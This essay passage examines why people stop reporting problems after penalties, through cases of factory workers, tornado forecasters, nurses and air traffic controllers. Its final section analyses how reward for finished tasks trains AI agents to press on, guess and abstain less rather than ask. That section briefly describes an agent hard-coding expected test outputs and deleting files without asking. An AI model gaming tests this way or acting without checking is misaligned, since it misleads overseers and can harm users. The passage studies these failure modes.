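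Many of them would also overestimate how often he blames callers. A fifth of the workers stop after their first call, and in their experience he blames everyone who calls. Those who stop after the second were blamed half the time. In all, 59% of workers stop within their first four calls, having been blamed more often than is usual for him, and they won't make the further calls that would correct the impression. If he then stops blaming callers altogether, only the 11% who still call will notice.

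People do describe becoming reluctant to speak up after a single reprimand, though such cases are extreme. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003), a man at a non-profit organization said that he had suggested some new ideas at a meeting. Senior managers looked at him as if he were crazy, and unkind emails followed. After that, he became cautious about speaking up.

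Most of the evidence for the hot stove effect comes from other settings. According to the online summary *Hot Stove Effect*, Dittmar and Duchin found that chief executives and finance officers who had lived through a bankruptcy or another financial shock at an earlier firm later borrowed and invested less. Fetchenhauer and Dunning used the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Someone who wrongly expects a stranger to cheat will avoid him, and so never sees him behave well. A worker's view of her supervisor is closer to this view of a stranger than to an executive's view of debt. But she can't avoid her supervisor completely, and she may form a fair opinion of his temper from everyday dealings unrelated to the cord.

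### Other people's reprimands

An employee can also learn to keep quiet without being penalized herself. Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 people with full-time jobs in consulting, finance, advertising and other industries, and 34 of them recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise something important with a superior. Of those 34, 26 indicated that colleagues also knew about the problem and were just as uneasy about mentioning it. A woman in financial services knew that someone else had complained to the boss and been told to expect nothing more. She concluded that complaining would get her nowhere and would only damage her own standing.

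Secondhand experience of this kind makes silence spread faster. If the five members of a team hear about every reprimand and react to each as if it were their own, they can all fall silent even though most of them may never have been reprimanded themselves. With the same supervisor, the chance that blame has silenced the whole team reaches 89% after ten calls in total, or only two per person.

Three worries were more common than retaliation. Twelve of the 40 people feared a bad label, such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 11 feared damaging a relationship, and ten thought that speaking up would make no difference. Nine feared retaliation, such as losing their job or missing a promotion. Most gave more than one reason. Milliken and colleagues speculate that coworkers trust a "troublemaker" less and leave her out of discussions, which makes it harder for her to get their help. Her work would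 then suffer, which would seem to confirm the label.

Labeling a worker a nuisance makes C_FA larger and harder to control. A supervisor who withdraws a reprimand still can't order the rest of the shift to stop thinking of the worker as a nuisance. Fear may also raise the worker's own estimate of C_FA. The paper cites research suggesting that frightened people more readily recall things that fit their fear, and so overestimate the danger.

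The interviews are better evidence of what people believed would happen if they spoke up than of what would have happened. The interviewees were all part-time MBA students, most of them fairly young, describing past events from memory. Their concerns also went well beyond immediate problems with a task. The topic they most often avoided was a colleague's or superior's competence, and complaining about a boss is riskier than reporting a crooked bolt. Still, 35% had kept quiet about the way their organization worked or how it could improve.

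### Rules nobody states

People can also hold back without thinking of any particular reprimand. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up at work is risky or out of place. In the first of their four studies, they interviewed people at a large corporation and found that such beliefs lay behind a reluctance to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. The company Agility Visual, in *Speaking upward is referred to as “voice”*, lists the five beliefs they identified:

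- Whoever helped create a process will probably take offence if someone suggests changing it.
- People should have solid data or a solution before they raise a problem.
- Raising a problem with the boss in front of people above him makes him look bad.
- It is wrong to embarrass the boss in front of the group by speaking up without telling him first.
- Speaking up harms one's career.

The belief that an alarm needs solid data amounts to a very high threshold. If the worker in the example waited until she was 95% sure a bolt was bad, she would report fewer than 3% of the bad ones. Asking for a solution as well defeats the purpose of the andon cord, which is there for people who need help finding one. Yet the advice sounds responsible, and a manager who tells his staff to bring him solutions instead of problems may not think he is discouraging anyone.

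Following such a rule can feel more like good manners than fear. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, write that speaking up can seem risky simply because it seems wrong or out of place. Glassenberg's *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (2012) describes how employees absorb these beliefs over time from their dealings with authority. A worker may well have learned hers at school or from a previous boss, and bring them to a plant where nobody has blamed her for anything.

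### Fear and futility

Fear of blame makes a worker expect more harm to herself from a call, while a sense of futility makes her expect less good from it. To separate the two, the calculation must include two factors that the simple rule left out, the effort that every call takes and the chance that a justified call won't lead anyone to fix the fault.

Suppose calling takes effort E and a false alarm brings blame F. Getting a real fault fixed is worth V to the worker, because she cares about the car or will have to deal with the consequences, and a justified call gets it fixed with probability r. If p is the probability that the fault is real, she calls when p × r × V is greater than E + (1 − p) × F, so her threshold is (E + F)/(r × V + F). The table uses E = 1, V = 20 and either F = 0 or F = 5. It also shows how many bad bolts she would report if she could still tell bad bolts from good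 ones as well as before.

| | Someone fixes every real fault she reports | Someone fixes one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| No blame | Threshold 5%; reports 84% of bad bolts | Threshold 50%; reports 32% |
| Blame of 5 | Threshold 24%; reports 54% | Threshold 86%; reports 9% |

Even without blame, futility can sharply reduce reporting. A plant that fixes only one reported fault in ten would receive reports of fewer than a third of its faults. If it fixed one in twenty, her threshold would reach 100%, and she would have no reason ever to call. A manager whose plant was in the bottom right-hand corner would raise reporting from 9% to 32% by announcing an amnesty, or to 54% by having every fault fixed and leaving the blame in place. With other numbers the amnesty could be the better choice, but doing both would raise reporting more than either would alone.

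UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* similarly reports that speaking up and holding back are only weakly correlated, so employees who often speak up may also often hold back. Speaking up depends more on whether people expect it to make a difference, while holding back depends more on whether they feel safe. An employee can bring her boss many ideas that she expects him to adopt and still hide a mistake she is afraid to admit.

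Silence caused by fear can also lead to more fear. In LSE Business Review, Kiewitz, Restubog and colleagues report that employees with abusive supervisors in their 2016 study were more afraid and withheld more to protect themselves. Employees who kept quiet out of fear were also more likely to describe their supervisor as abusive a year later. The researchers see a vicious circle in which supervisors get away with abuse because nobody objects. The link may have a simpler explanation, since a supervisor who is abusive one year will probably be abusive the next whether or not anyone complains. Employees who were comfortable standing up for themselves were less affected, but the researchers doubt that assertiveness training would solve the problem, because they think even the most assertive person is likely to fall silent if nothing changes.

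Feeling powerless could contribute to both kinds of silence, because someone with little power is easy to punish and easy to ignore. Morrison, See and Pan found that a sense of powerlessness was key to employees' silence, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. They ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys of healthcare workers and employees in a range of industries.

### After the penalty has gone

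Suppose the plant now sincerely promises not to punish anyone for a false alarm. The worker has heard promises before and wants to see for herself. Her supervisor used to reprimand her for one false alarm in five. Each reprimand carried a penalty of 25, so the average penalty per false alarm was 5, as in the earlier example.

She learns little from a single civil response, because he was already civil four times out of five. If she starts out thinking it equally likely that he has stopped giving reprimands and that he hasn't, each civil response multiplies the odds that he has stopped by 1/0.8, or 1.25. One reprimand would be enough for her to know he hasn't stopped, but she needs 14 civil responses in a row to be 95% sure that he has.

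Those 14 responses also have to follow false alarms, because he never blamed her for finding a bad bolt, so thanking her for one doesn't show that he has changed. But a worker with a threshold of 71% raises fewer than two false alarms per thousand bolts, so she would check about 8,700 bolts before raising 14. With one bolt per car and one car a minute, that would take about 18 eight-hour shifts. If she had used the firm's threshold all along, she would have needed about 50 bolts, or less than an hour. A worker who has stopped raising alarms altogether will never get evidence that he has changed.

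She could test him on purpose, and on these numbers she probably should. At worst she loses 25 from one more reprimand, while by staying silent she loses nearly 100 for every thousand bolts. The hot stove effect is therefore not inevitable for someone who thinks ahead and can risk an experiment. The experiment is harder to recommend to someone who expects it to give them a lasting reputation as a nuisance, or who doesn't expect to stay long enough to benefit.

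An amnesty also doesn't change workers' belief that speaking up is futile, or their unspoken rules about when to do it. A worker who believes it's wrong to raise a concern without solid data may not think the amnesty applies to her. Managers who see no increase in calls might then conclude that the penalty never mattered, or that there was nothing to report.

Other people can supply the evidence that a silent worker won't collect for herself. The summary *Hot Stove Effect* describes in general terms how friends and bosses expose people to things they would otherwise have avoided. If a teammate pulls the cord over a sound bolt and the team leader thanks him, everyone within earshot learns, at no risk to themselves, that a false alarm can go unpunished. The lamp and the tone make a pull on an assembly line unusually public. When someone raises a doubt in a manager's office, coworkers don't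 hear the manager's gracious reply, although word of a bad reception may still get around.

Shared beliefs could also explain why workers at a new plant, such as Ford's at Dearborn, hardly used the cord from the start. They may have brought their expectations from older plants, and so avoided the cord without first being penalized for pulling it at the new one. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have asked them what they thought would happen if they pulled it.

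## What happened where the penalty for reporting changed

Weather forecasters, nurses and air traffic controllers have to decide whether to raise an alarm or file a report. There is some evidence from each job of what happens when the penalty for doing so rises, though it is messier than the invented figures for the worker and her bolts.

The evidence also covers two kinds of report, warnings of danger and admissions of mistakes. People often call both "speaking up", but a penalty affects them differently. A forecaster who warns of a tornado that never forms has raised a false alarm, and so has a nurse who calls an emergency team to a patient who turns out to be well. An air traffic controller who reports that he let two aircraft get too close is admitting a mistake, and he has more to fear if his report proves correct than if it doesn't.

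### Tornado warnings after 2011

*Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) examined US warnings from 1986 to 2016. Its main measure of detection was the share of tornadoes for which forecasters issued a warning before the tornado began. That share rose from 26% in 1986 to 70% in 2011. It fell to about 62% in 2012 and was between 47% and 53% in each of the next four years. The table averages the paper's annual figures.

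| Share of tornadoes | 2008–2011 | 2012–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning came before the tornado began | 66% | 53% |
| Warning came during the tornado | 9% | 12% |
| No warning before or during it | 25% | 35% |

False alarms fell too. In 2008–2011, about 75% of tornado warnings were false alarms. Brooks and Correia calculate that if forecasters in that position demand more evidence before warning, detection should fall about two percentage points for each point the false alarm ratio falls, and they find that the record fits. A 13-point drop in detection would therefore put the later ratio at roughly 69%.

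After the tornadoes of spring 2011, particularly the one that hit Joplin, Missouri, the National Weather Service faced calls to reduce false alarms. Brooks and Correia think forecasters responded by raising their threshold for issuing warnings. If forecasters had become worse at recognizing tornadoes, they should have missed more without raising fewer false alarms. Instead, the detection rate and the false alarm rate both fell, as would be expected if forecasters were just as skilled but waited until they were surer. Differences in tornado strength account for less than a tenth of the drop in detection. The performance of severe thunderstorm warnings, where false alarms didn't receive the same emphasis, barely changed in 2012.

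But the Weather Service also cut the usual length of its warnings in 2012, from 45 minutes to 30. A tornado that touches down 40 minutes after a warning begins would fall within a 45-minute warning but not a 30-minute one, however confident the forecaster was. Brooks and Correia consider the higher threshold the more important cause, but they don't work out how much of the drop each change explains.

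The evidence of pressure is also indirect. Brooks and Correia call their method archaeological because they infer what the Weather Service valued from its past warnings. They did not interview forecasters or show that anyone had suffered for a false alarm. The case shows what probably happened when an organization started to care more about false alarms, which it could do without blaming anyone.

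The new threshold may have been justified. If each successful warning covers one tornado, the estimated change means about 80 fewer false warnings and about 13 more tornadoes without advance warning for every 100 tornadoes. That is roughly six fewer false warnings for each additional tornado without advance warning, so under the threshold rule the change is worthwhile only if such a tornado does less than about six times the harm of a false warning. Brooks and Correia know of no research that estimates these harms. Most of the additional tornadoes without advance warning were weak, which makes the change easier to defend.

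Detection settled at about half instead of continuing towards zero, so the threshold for issuing a warning had risen, but warning had not gone extinct. Forecasters usually find out when they have missed a tornado, whereas the silent worker may never hear about the bad bolt.

### Nurses and the emergency team

Many hospitals have a medical emergency team, or rapid response team, of intensive care staff who come to a ward when a patient is deteriorating. At the Austin Hospital in Melbourne, any staff member can call the team if a patient's heart rate falls below 40 or rises above 130 beats a minute, for example, or just because they are worried. Some of these patients turn out to need nothing, and researchers have asked nurses whether the prospect of criticism discourages them from calling.

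Fear of criticism apparently put off very few nurses at the Austin, where staff had been taught for years that nobody should criticize a colleague for calling. In 2005, interviewers asked 351 of the hospital's ward nurses to fill in an anonymous questionnaire. Ten percent said they were reluctant to call because they feared criticism if the patient was not that unwell, which would make the call a false alarm. Only 2% disliked calling because they expected criticism for not looking after the patient well enough. Surveys on speaking up can easily miss the difference between these two fears. The nurses completed the questionnaire in front of an interviewer, so some may have played down their fears.

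A later Canadian survey did find that fear of criticism was a barrier to calling the medical emergency team, according to *A survey of nurses' beliefs about the medical emergency team system* (2010), summarized on AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety. Another PSNet summary describes an Australian children's hospital where almost a quarter of nurses said that team members had reacted badly to being called, which made the nurses less likely to call again. Many doctors and nurses there also explicitly discouraged colleagues from calling.

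*Factors affecting attitudes and barriers towards a medical emergency team*, an Italian survey, found that 21% of staff were reluctant to call the team even for a patient who met the official criteria, when the hospital's own rules would almost certainly justify the call. Staff who had completed a training program about the team were just as reluctant. The main obstacle was that nurses went to the doctor covering the ward first. At the Austin, 72% of nurses said they would do the same, against hospital protocol. Nurses may do this out of habit or respect for rank rather than fear.

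Most of the nurses interviewed for *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score* had had frustrating, intimidating or distressing encounters with the team. One felt talked down to when the team asked whether she had tried equipment that her ward didn't have. Many had stopped calling on their own initiative and treated the team as a last resort. The review *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills* quotes a nurse who was asked "So why'd you call?" when her patient had merely fainted.

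Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues (2025), in *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, interviewed six nurses at a teaching hospital in Ontario. One worried that the team would arrive and think, "you guys call me again for this?" Nurses also hesitated when they had heard an earlier call over the loudspeaker, because they thought the team might be busy. A loudspeaker call is even more public than a cord pull, but people elsewhere in the hospital don't hear whether the team thanked the nurse. One nurse said she found it easier to call again after team members told her it was fine to have called. This is some support for thanking people after a false alarm, though it comes from one person. Fitzgerald, who conducted all the interviews, was a member of the hospital's team, and three of the six nurses knew this.

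*Assessment of Rapid Response Teams at Top-Performing Hospitals for In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Dukes, Bunch and colleagues, 2019) draws on 158 interviews at nine hospitals with different resuscitation results. Nurses at the best-performing hospitals could call the team on their own judgement without fear of reprisal, while nurses at the others worried about the consequences. However, teams at the best hospitals also typically had no other clinical duties, whereas those elsewhere had to leave other work to answer a call. As with Toyota's team leaders, it is hard to separate the effect of a friendly response from that of having someone free to respond.

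### What more calls did for patients

If fear reduces the number of calls, the harm depends on what those calls would have achieved. Jones, Bellomo and colleagues (2005), in *Long term effect of a medical emergency team on cardiac arrests*, compared the Austin before and after it introduced its emergency team. Cardiac arrests fell from 4.06 per 1,000 admissions to 1.90, and to 1.3 in 2004. Years with more emergency calls had fewer arrests, about one fewer for every 17 additional calls.

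If the calls caused the improvement, a manager who judged each one by whether it had prevented a cardiac arrest would consider 16 out of 17 unnecessary. Some of those 16 would still have helped the patient in other ways, and nobody could have known beforehand which call would prevent an arrest. Criticizing nurses for the 16 could easily discourage them from making the call that does.

But the figure of 17 comes from a few yearly totals at one hospital. Cardiac arrests fell by 40% while the Austin was preparing its staff for the new team, before the team had answered any calls. Better training may therefore explain much of the improvement.

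The MERIT trial also provides contrary evidence. It randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a team or carry on as before, and found no statistically significant difference in cardiac arrests. Jones and colleagues point out that it measured results for only six months, and that the hospitals averaged 8.3 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, a fifth of the Austin's rate. Half of the patients who had a cardiac arrest had already met the criteria for calling the team, but nobody had called it. The trial may be better evidence about teams that staff rarely call than about what a busy team can do.

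*Effect of introduction of a rapid response system* followed a children's hospital for 20 years after the hospital introduced a rapid response team. Deaths per admission fell by 40% within a year, and eventually to about a third of the original rate. Years with more calls to the team tended to have lower mortality, but the number of calls explained only 22% of the variation in mortality. Other improvements in medicine over the two decades could account for some of the fall.

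Nobody in these studies deliberately changed how the team treated nurses and then counted both calls and cardiac arrests. The closest case is the Austin, where nurses had little fear of criticism, calls were frequent and the number of arrests fell. When the hospital was introducing the team, informal surveys of nurses suggested that fear of criticism was an important barrier to calling, but the results are unpublished. This makes it hard to know how much that fear declined, or whether the decline led to more calls.

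### When the report is about one's own mistake

A penalty for false alarms leaves people free to report problems they are sure about. A penalty for one's own mistakes doesn't, because certainty offers no protection. Suppose a controller thinks there is a probability p that he let two aircraft get closer than the rules allow. Reporting it takes effort E. If he is right, the report leads to a safety improvement that he values at V, but it also brings him a penalty B. If he is wrong, nothing happens. He reports when

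p × (V − B) > E

With V = 20, E = 1 and no penalty, he reports anything he thinks is more than 5% likely to be real. A penalty of 10 raises that threshold to 10%, and a penalty of 15 raises it to 20%. At 19, even certainty isn't enough for him to report. If a penalty of 19 applied only to false alarms, the threshold would be 51%. Since serious mistakes usually bring heavier penalties, the first reports to disappear may be the ones the organization most needs.

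Dutch controllers faced this kind of penalty after an incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on 10 December 1998. According to the case history *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was accelerating for take-off in poor visibility when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 under tow crossing the runway ahead and stopped in time. A trainee controller had cleared them for take-off because he thought the tow had finished crossing. An assistant had told him where she believed the tow was, but she had no ground radar screen. The button labels on the new stop-light control panel were ambiguous, and the trainee's coach was also supervising the tower.

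LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organization, investigated the incident and made 23 recommendations, all aimed at faults in the system. The national transport safety board made nine more. Two years after the incident, a prosecutor charged the trainee, the coach and the assistant with providing air traffic control dangerously. In August 2001 a judge acquitted the assistant and sentenced the other two to a fine of about $450 or 20 days in jail. In September 2002 an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no punishment.

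According to the case history, controllers submitted 50% fewer incident reports over the years of the proceedings. LVNL (2024) says that reports "tumbled" after the convictions in 2002. The two accounts differ slightly on the timing, and neither gives yearly totals. LVNL also had an interest in the outcome, because it employed the controllers and wanted more legal protection for reports. It calls the episode one of the few reported cases in which prosecutions demonstrably reduced reporting at an air traffic control organization, so evidence of this effect is limited.

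The eventual punishment was also light or nonexistent. Controllers may have feared the years of uncertainty more than the fine, and the appeal court acknowledged that the prosecution had deeply affected the three defendants' lives. The drop in reports, like the drop in cord pulls at NUMMI, could also mean that people made fewer mistakes, perhaps because of the 23 recommendations, though that seems unlikely to explain the whole drop. Conversely, a control tower whose managers welcome reports may appear to make more mistakes than one where people hide them.

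*What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code and Safety Reporting* (Houtman, 2009) draws on 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires from people in aviation, the courts and related fields. Houtman concluded that harsher use of criminal law was associated with less willingness to report in some areas. He had spent about 20 years in the Dutch aviation police before becoming an investigator at Dutch air traffic control, so he knew both sides. However, people may have told him what they thought a former policeman or a colleague wanted to hear.

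Some of the people he interviewed did not know that an honest account could get them arrested. He described an imaginary mid-air collision to a 28-year-old pilot, who said she would tell the police that she hadn't seen the other aircraft. She was appalled when he told her that she could then be arrested for involuntary manslaughter. A penalty can discourage only people who know about it, so a widely reported prosecution may silence far more people than the few it directly affects.

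The Netherlands later gave reporters more protection, which LVNL dates from January 2007. Prosecutors don't normally pursue an unintentional mistake that they know about only from a mandatory report. They also can't use the report as evidence against the person who filed it, though they can use it against someone else. Intentional acts and gross negligence don't get the same protection, so a controller who has made a bad mistake must guess whether a prosecutor would call it gross negligence. A controller who reports an incident may also still expose a colleague.

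LVNL says that prosecutors have brought no civil or commercial aviation cases for more than ten years and that it now has an excellent reporting culture, but it gives no report counts to show how far reporting recovered. It also credits feedback to people who report, open discussion of incidents and quarterly meetings with prosecutors, so the improvement can't be attributed to legal protection alone.

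### Denmark's protected reports

In Denmark, reports fell even without a prosecution. According to slides from the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007), the freedom of information act forced the authority to reveal the contents of incident reports in 1997. Aircraft operators protested, and accident investigators stopped giving the authority additional information. In 1998 the authority received half as many reports as in 1996.

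The fall suggests that exposure alone can make people stop reporting. But the comparison covers only two years, and the number of incidents may also have changed. Operators and investigators had their own reasons to object to disclosure, so it isn't clear how much of the fall came from individual pilots and controllers worrying about themselves.

Denmark changed its law on flight safety reporting in 2001. *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* describes how the new system gave pilots and controllers strict immunity from penalties for reporting and kept their reports confidential. Anyone who broke that confidentiality could be punished.

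The law also made reporting compulsory, so any increase that followed could have come from the immunity, the confidentiality, the new duty, or all three. To separate their effects, Denmark would have had to introduce them at different times or in different places. A similar problem arose at NUMMI, where Toyota both required workers to stop the line and promised them help.

An early analysis of the new reports found many cases with a potential risk of a runway incursion (someone or something being on a runway when it shouldn't be), according to a Danish paper published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The Schiphol incident was one of these cases. The Danish authority and aviation service providers took action in response. About 24% of the reports concerned air traffic, so the system was collecting information from well beyond the control towers.

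### Reports that nobody acts on

Making it safe to report does little good if nobody acts on what people say. In *Deafening silence?* (2014), Jones and Kelly argue that research on healthcare has focused too much on why employees stay silent. They point to several British public inquiries into organizations that had ignored their staff's concerns, often for a long time. They also think researchers and policymakers have neglected the many ways of raising a problem that fall between silence and whistleblowing.

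The inquiries show that employees sometimes speak up without effect, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens and don't show whether it is more common than silence. Inquiries usually begin after something has gone badly wrong, so they are less likely to examine a hospital where managers acted on the first warning and prevented a disaster. Investigators can also find an ignored complaint more easily than a worry that someone never mentioned.

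Being ignored can also silence people. Jones and Kelly predict that employees will eventually stop raising concerns if their organization disregards them, and that more will speak up if it listens. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a worker stops calling because nobody fixes the faults she reports. Employees who are silent when surveyed may therefore have spoken up for years without result.

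Two of the nurses in Ontario described being ignored on a ward. One suggested calling the emergency team because a patient wasn't making much progress, but the doctors told her they had the situation under control. Calling anyway could look like she didn't trust them. The other said it was really hard to call after a doctor had disagreed with her, because it meant claiming that her judgement was better than his. Both nurses had doctors within reach, and the emergency team gave them a second chance to find someone who would listen.

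Reports to LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organization, fell once a prosecutor became involved, even though LVNL did listen. It investigated the Schiphol incident within three months and blamed faulty equipment and organization rather than the people in the tower. But it could not promise its controllers how someone outside the organization would treat them.

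## How reward for finished tasks teaches a model not to stop

Training that rewards only finished tasks can make an AI agent less likely to stop and ask, even if nobody penalizes it for asking.

### One round of training

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the same programming task. In two of them it stops to report that a requirement is missing, which ends the attempt and earns a reward of 0. In the other six it writes a program anyway. Two of those programs pass the tests and earn 1, while four fail and earn 0.

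*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives the formula that Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, uses to compare such attempts. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in attempts with positive scores, and less likely to repeat those it made in attempts with negative scores. Researchers call this a policy-gradient update, where "policy" means how a model chooses its actions.

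Two successes in eight attempts give an average reward of 0.25.

| What the agent did | Attempts | Reward for each | Reward minus average | Total for the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped and asked | 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| Pressed on and failed | 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −1.00 |
| Pressed on and succeeded | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.50 |

The six attempts that continued gained a total of 0.50, or about 0.08 each on average, while each attempt that stopped lost 0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, makes these numbers larger without changing their signs. After the update, the agent will stop slightly less often on this task, and probably on similar ones.

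Stopping becomes rarer although it earns exactly as much as a failed program, because it never earns the 1 that pressing on sometimes does.

### What a stop would have to pay

Stopping becomes more common only if its reward is greater than the chance of succeeding by pressing on. If each of the two stops earned a reward of r, the group's average would be (2 + 2r)/8. A stop would beat that average only if r were more than 1/3, the share of the other six attempts that succeeded. If r were 0.5, a stop would score 0.125 above the group's average, and an attempt that pressed on would score about 0.04 below it on average. Levitt and Snyder's employee makes the same comparison when he decides whether to warn his employer about a failing project.

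The reward needed to make stopping worthwhile rises as the agent improves. Once the agent succeeds in 60% of the attempts in which it continues, a reward of 0.5 for stopping is again less than it can expect from continuing. This is reasonable if the agent has become better at working out what the user wants, but less so if it has only become better at passing the tests.

The reward also leaves out the harm a wrong guess can do. A program that fails harmlessly and one that deletes a customer's records both earn 0, the same as stopping. If every failure earned −1 instead, continuing would earn an average of −0.33 in the example, and stopping, which earns 0, would become more common without any bonus.

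In the cases so far, stopping ended the attempt. If somebody replies and the agent can carry on, asking may be worthwhile. According to *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025), asking is better than answering directly if the expected gain in accuracy is greater than the penalty for asking. Suppose a reply about the missing requirement raised the agent's chance of success from one in three to nine in ten. A reward for finished tasks would then favour asking, even with no reward for the question itself.

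Reward for finished tasks would not encourage an agent to ask a question whose answer doesn't help it pass the tests. An agent that asks whether it may delete some old files gains no reward from the reply if the tests never check those files. If asking uses up time, the agent does slightly worse than if it had just deleted them.

### Impossible tasks and untried actions

If a task is impossible and the grader scores it correctly, all eight attempts earn 0, which is also their average. No attempt scores above or below the average, so training on them gives the model no reason to stop more or less often. If training on finished tasks makes a model silent about impossible ones, the cause must be something other than correctly graded attempts at impossible tasks.

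A model's failure to stop on impossible tasks could come from generalization. The same model handles possible and impossible tasks, and a missing requirement may look much the same in both. If the model was rewarded for pressing on when a guess could succeed, it may also press on when no guess can.

It could also come from a grader that accepts bad work. An agent might pass a set of tests by writing the expected outputs directly into its program. If one of the six attempts that press on does this and earns 1, the average reward becomes 0.125. Stopping then scores 0.125 below the average, and pressing on scores about 0.04 above it on average, so training on the impossible task now discourages stopping, as it did on the possible one.

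As stops become rarer, training has fewer chances to correct the trend. If the agent stops in 1% of its attempts, about 92% of groups of eight will contain no stop. The scores in such a group add up to zero across the attempts, all of which continued, so the update has no net effect on the decision whether to stop. If the developers then began rewarding stops generously, only about one group in 13 would contain a stop that earned the new reward, and none would if the agent never stopped. This is a version of the hot stove effect, except that the worker with the cord could decide to test her supervisor, while the agent tries a stop only if chance produces one.

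Li and colleagues found something like this when they trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about financial tables. Some questions were ambiguous, for example because they didn't specify a year, and the model could ask a simulated user for clarification. Before reinforcement learning, it never asked in tests. After training that rewarded only the final answer, it asked for clarification on 8.7% of the ambiguous questions. When training also rewarded asking, it did so on 87.3%.

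The model that asked more gave better final answers, scoring 0.795 out of 1 against 0.683. The other model was rewarded only for its final answers, so asking would have increased its reward, but it had hardly learned to ask. It never had a habit of asking, so this is a failure to learn one rather than extinction. The result comes from a single training run for each reward.

### Other costs of asking

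Some training rewards do penalize questions. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated household robot to fetch objects from vague instructions, such as a request for "the cup" in a house with several cups. The robot received a reward of 10 for completing the task and smaller rewards for useful questions and intermediate steps. It lost 0.05 for every question beyond a set limit and 0.01 for every step of any kind.

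The delay reduced the model's reward more than either charge did. Like many training procedures, this one valued later rewards less, by 1% per step. Ten steps before the end of a task, success was worth about 9.04, and a question that took one more step reduced that by 0.09, nearly twice the explicit charge. A general preference for speed can therefore discourage questions even if nothing penalizes them directly. But a question that raised the chance of success by two percentage points would still increase the expected reward, even after all three reductions, which total about 0.15.

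In some training environments nobody answers questions, so asking one uses up a turn and gains the model nothing. Simulating a person is possible but takes a lot of computation. Ramrakhya and colleagues explain that having a language model answer and score questions during training would have made it dramatically slower, so they limited the robot to three kinds of yes-or-no question whose answers they could work out in advance. Developers who build thousands of programming tasks have a similar reason to leave out a simulated user.

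The people who rate a model's replies may also prefer direct answers. Annotators usually read a conversation and rank several possible replies without seeing what each would lead to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that this makes a complete answer look better than a question, even if the answer assumes something the user never said.

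Annotators may undervalue a model's questions when they see only one reply. To correct for this, the researchers had simulated users answer each question and then judged the model's next reply. Models trained on these judgements gave answers that matched users' intentions about 4–5% better than models trained in the usual way. This supports the idea that annotators undervalue questions, but it doesn't show how much of existing models' reluctance to ask comes from such ratings, an explanation the researchers call speculation.

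Another bias can arise when developers train a model on its best attempts. Suppose a user's request has two equally likely meanings, a correct answer earns 100 points, and asking a question subtracts 2. Guessing earns 100 half the time and 0 the other half, while asking first always earns 98. Asking is far better on average, but the best single attempt is a lucky guess. Berant and colleagues noticed this problem and avoided it by first choosing the course of action with the highest average reward, then picking examples of it.

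Finally, many tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions with four options each. Both can answer 60 correctly. The first guesses at the other 40 and gets about ten right, so it scores about 70, with about 30 wrong answers. The second answers "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60, with none wrong. A developer who chooses the model with the higher score will choose the one that guesses.

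Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer would bring both models to 60, and deducting a full point would leave the guesser with 40. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses w points, guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above w/(1 + w). With no deduction, that threshold is zero, so even a wild guess is worth making. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) cites *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) for the broader argument that rewards favouring guesses over abstention make models overconfident.

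### Maths problems without an answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how rewarding only correct answers during training affects abstention. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 problems, mostly from maths competitions. A correct answer earned 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

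The models then took three tests made up entirely of unanswerable questions. One test problem was originally a puzzle in which someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, and the solver has to identify it from the average of the rest. Without the words "starting with 1", the erased number could be 7, 21, 37 or 40, so the puzzle has no single answer. A model with the standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and confidently answered 37. An agent does much the same when it guesses at a missing requirement.

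After standard training, most of the models almost never said "I don't know" to such questions. Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. Each cell in the table shows the result after standard training, then the result after training with the unanswerable problems. The last column is an unweighted average of their accuracy figures for five tests of solvable problems.

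| Model | "I don't know" to unanswerable word problems | "I don't know" to unanswerable factual questions | "I don't know" to altered competition problems | Accuracy on solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 53% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 34% → 32% |
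| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 49% → 47% |

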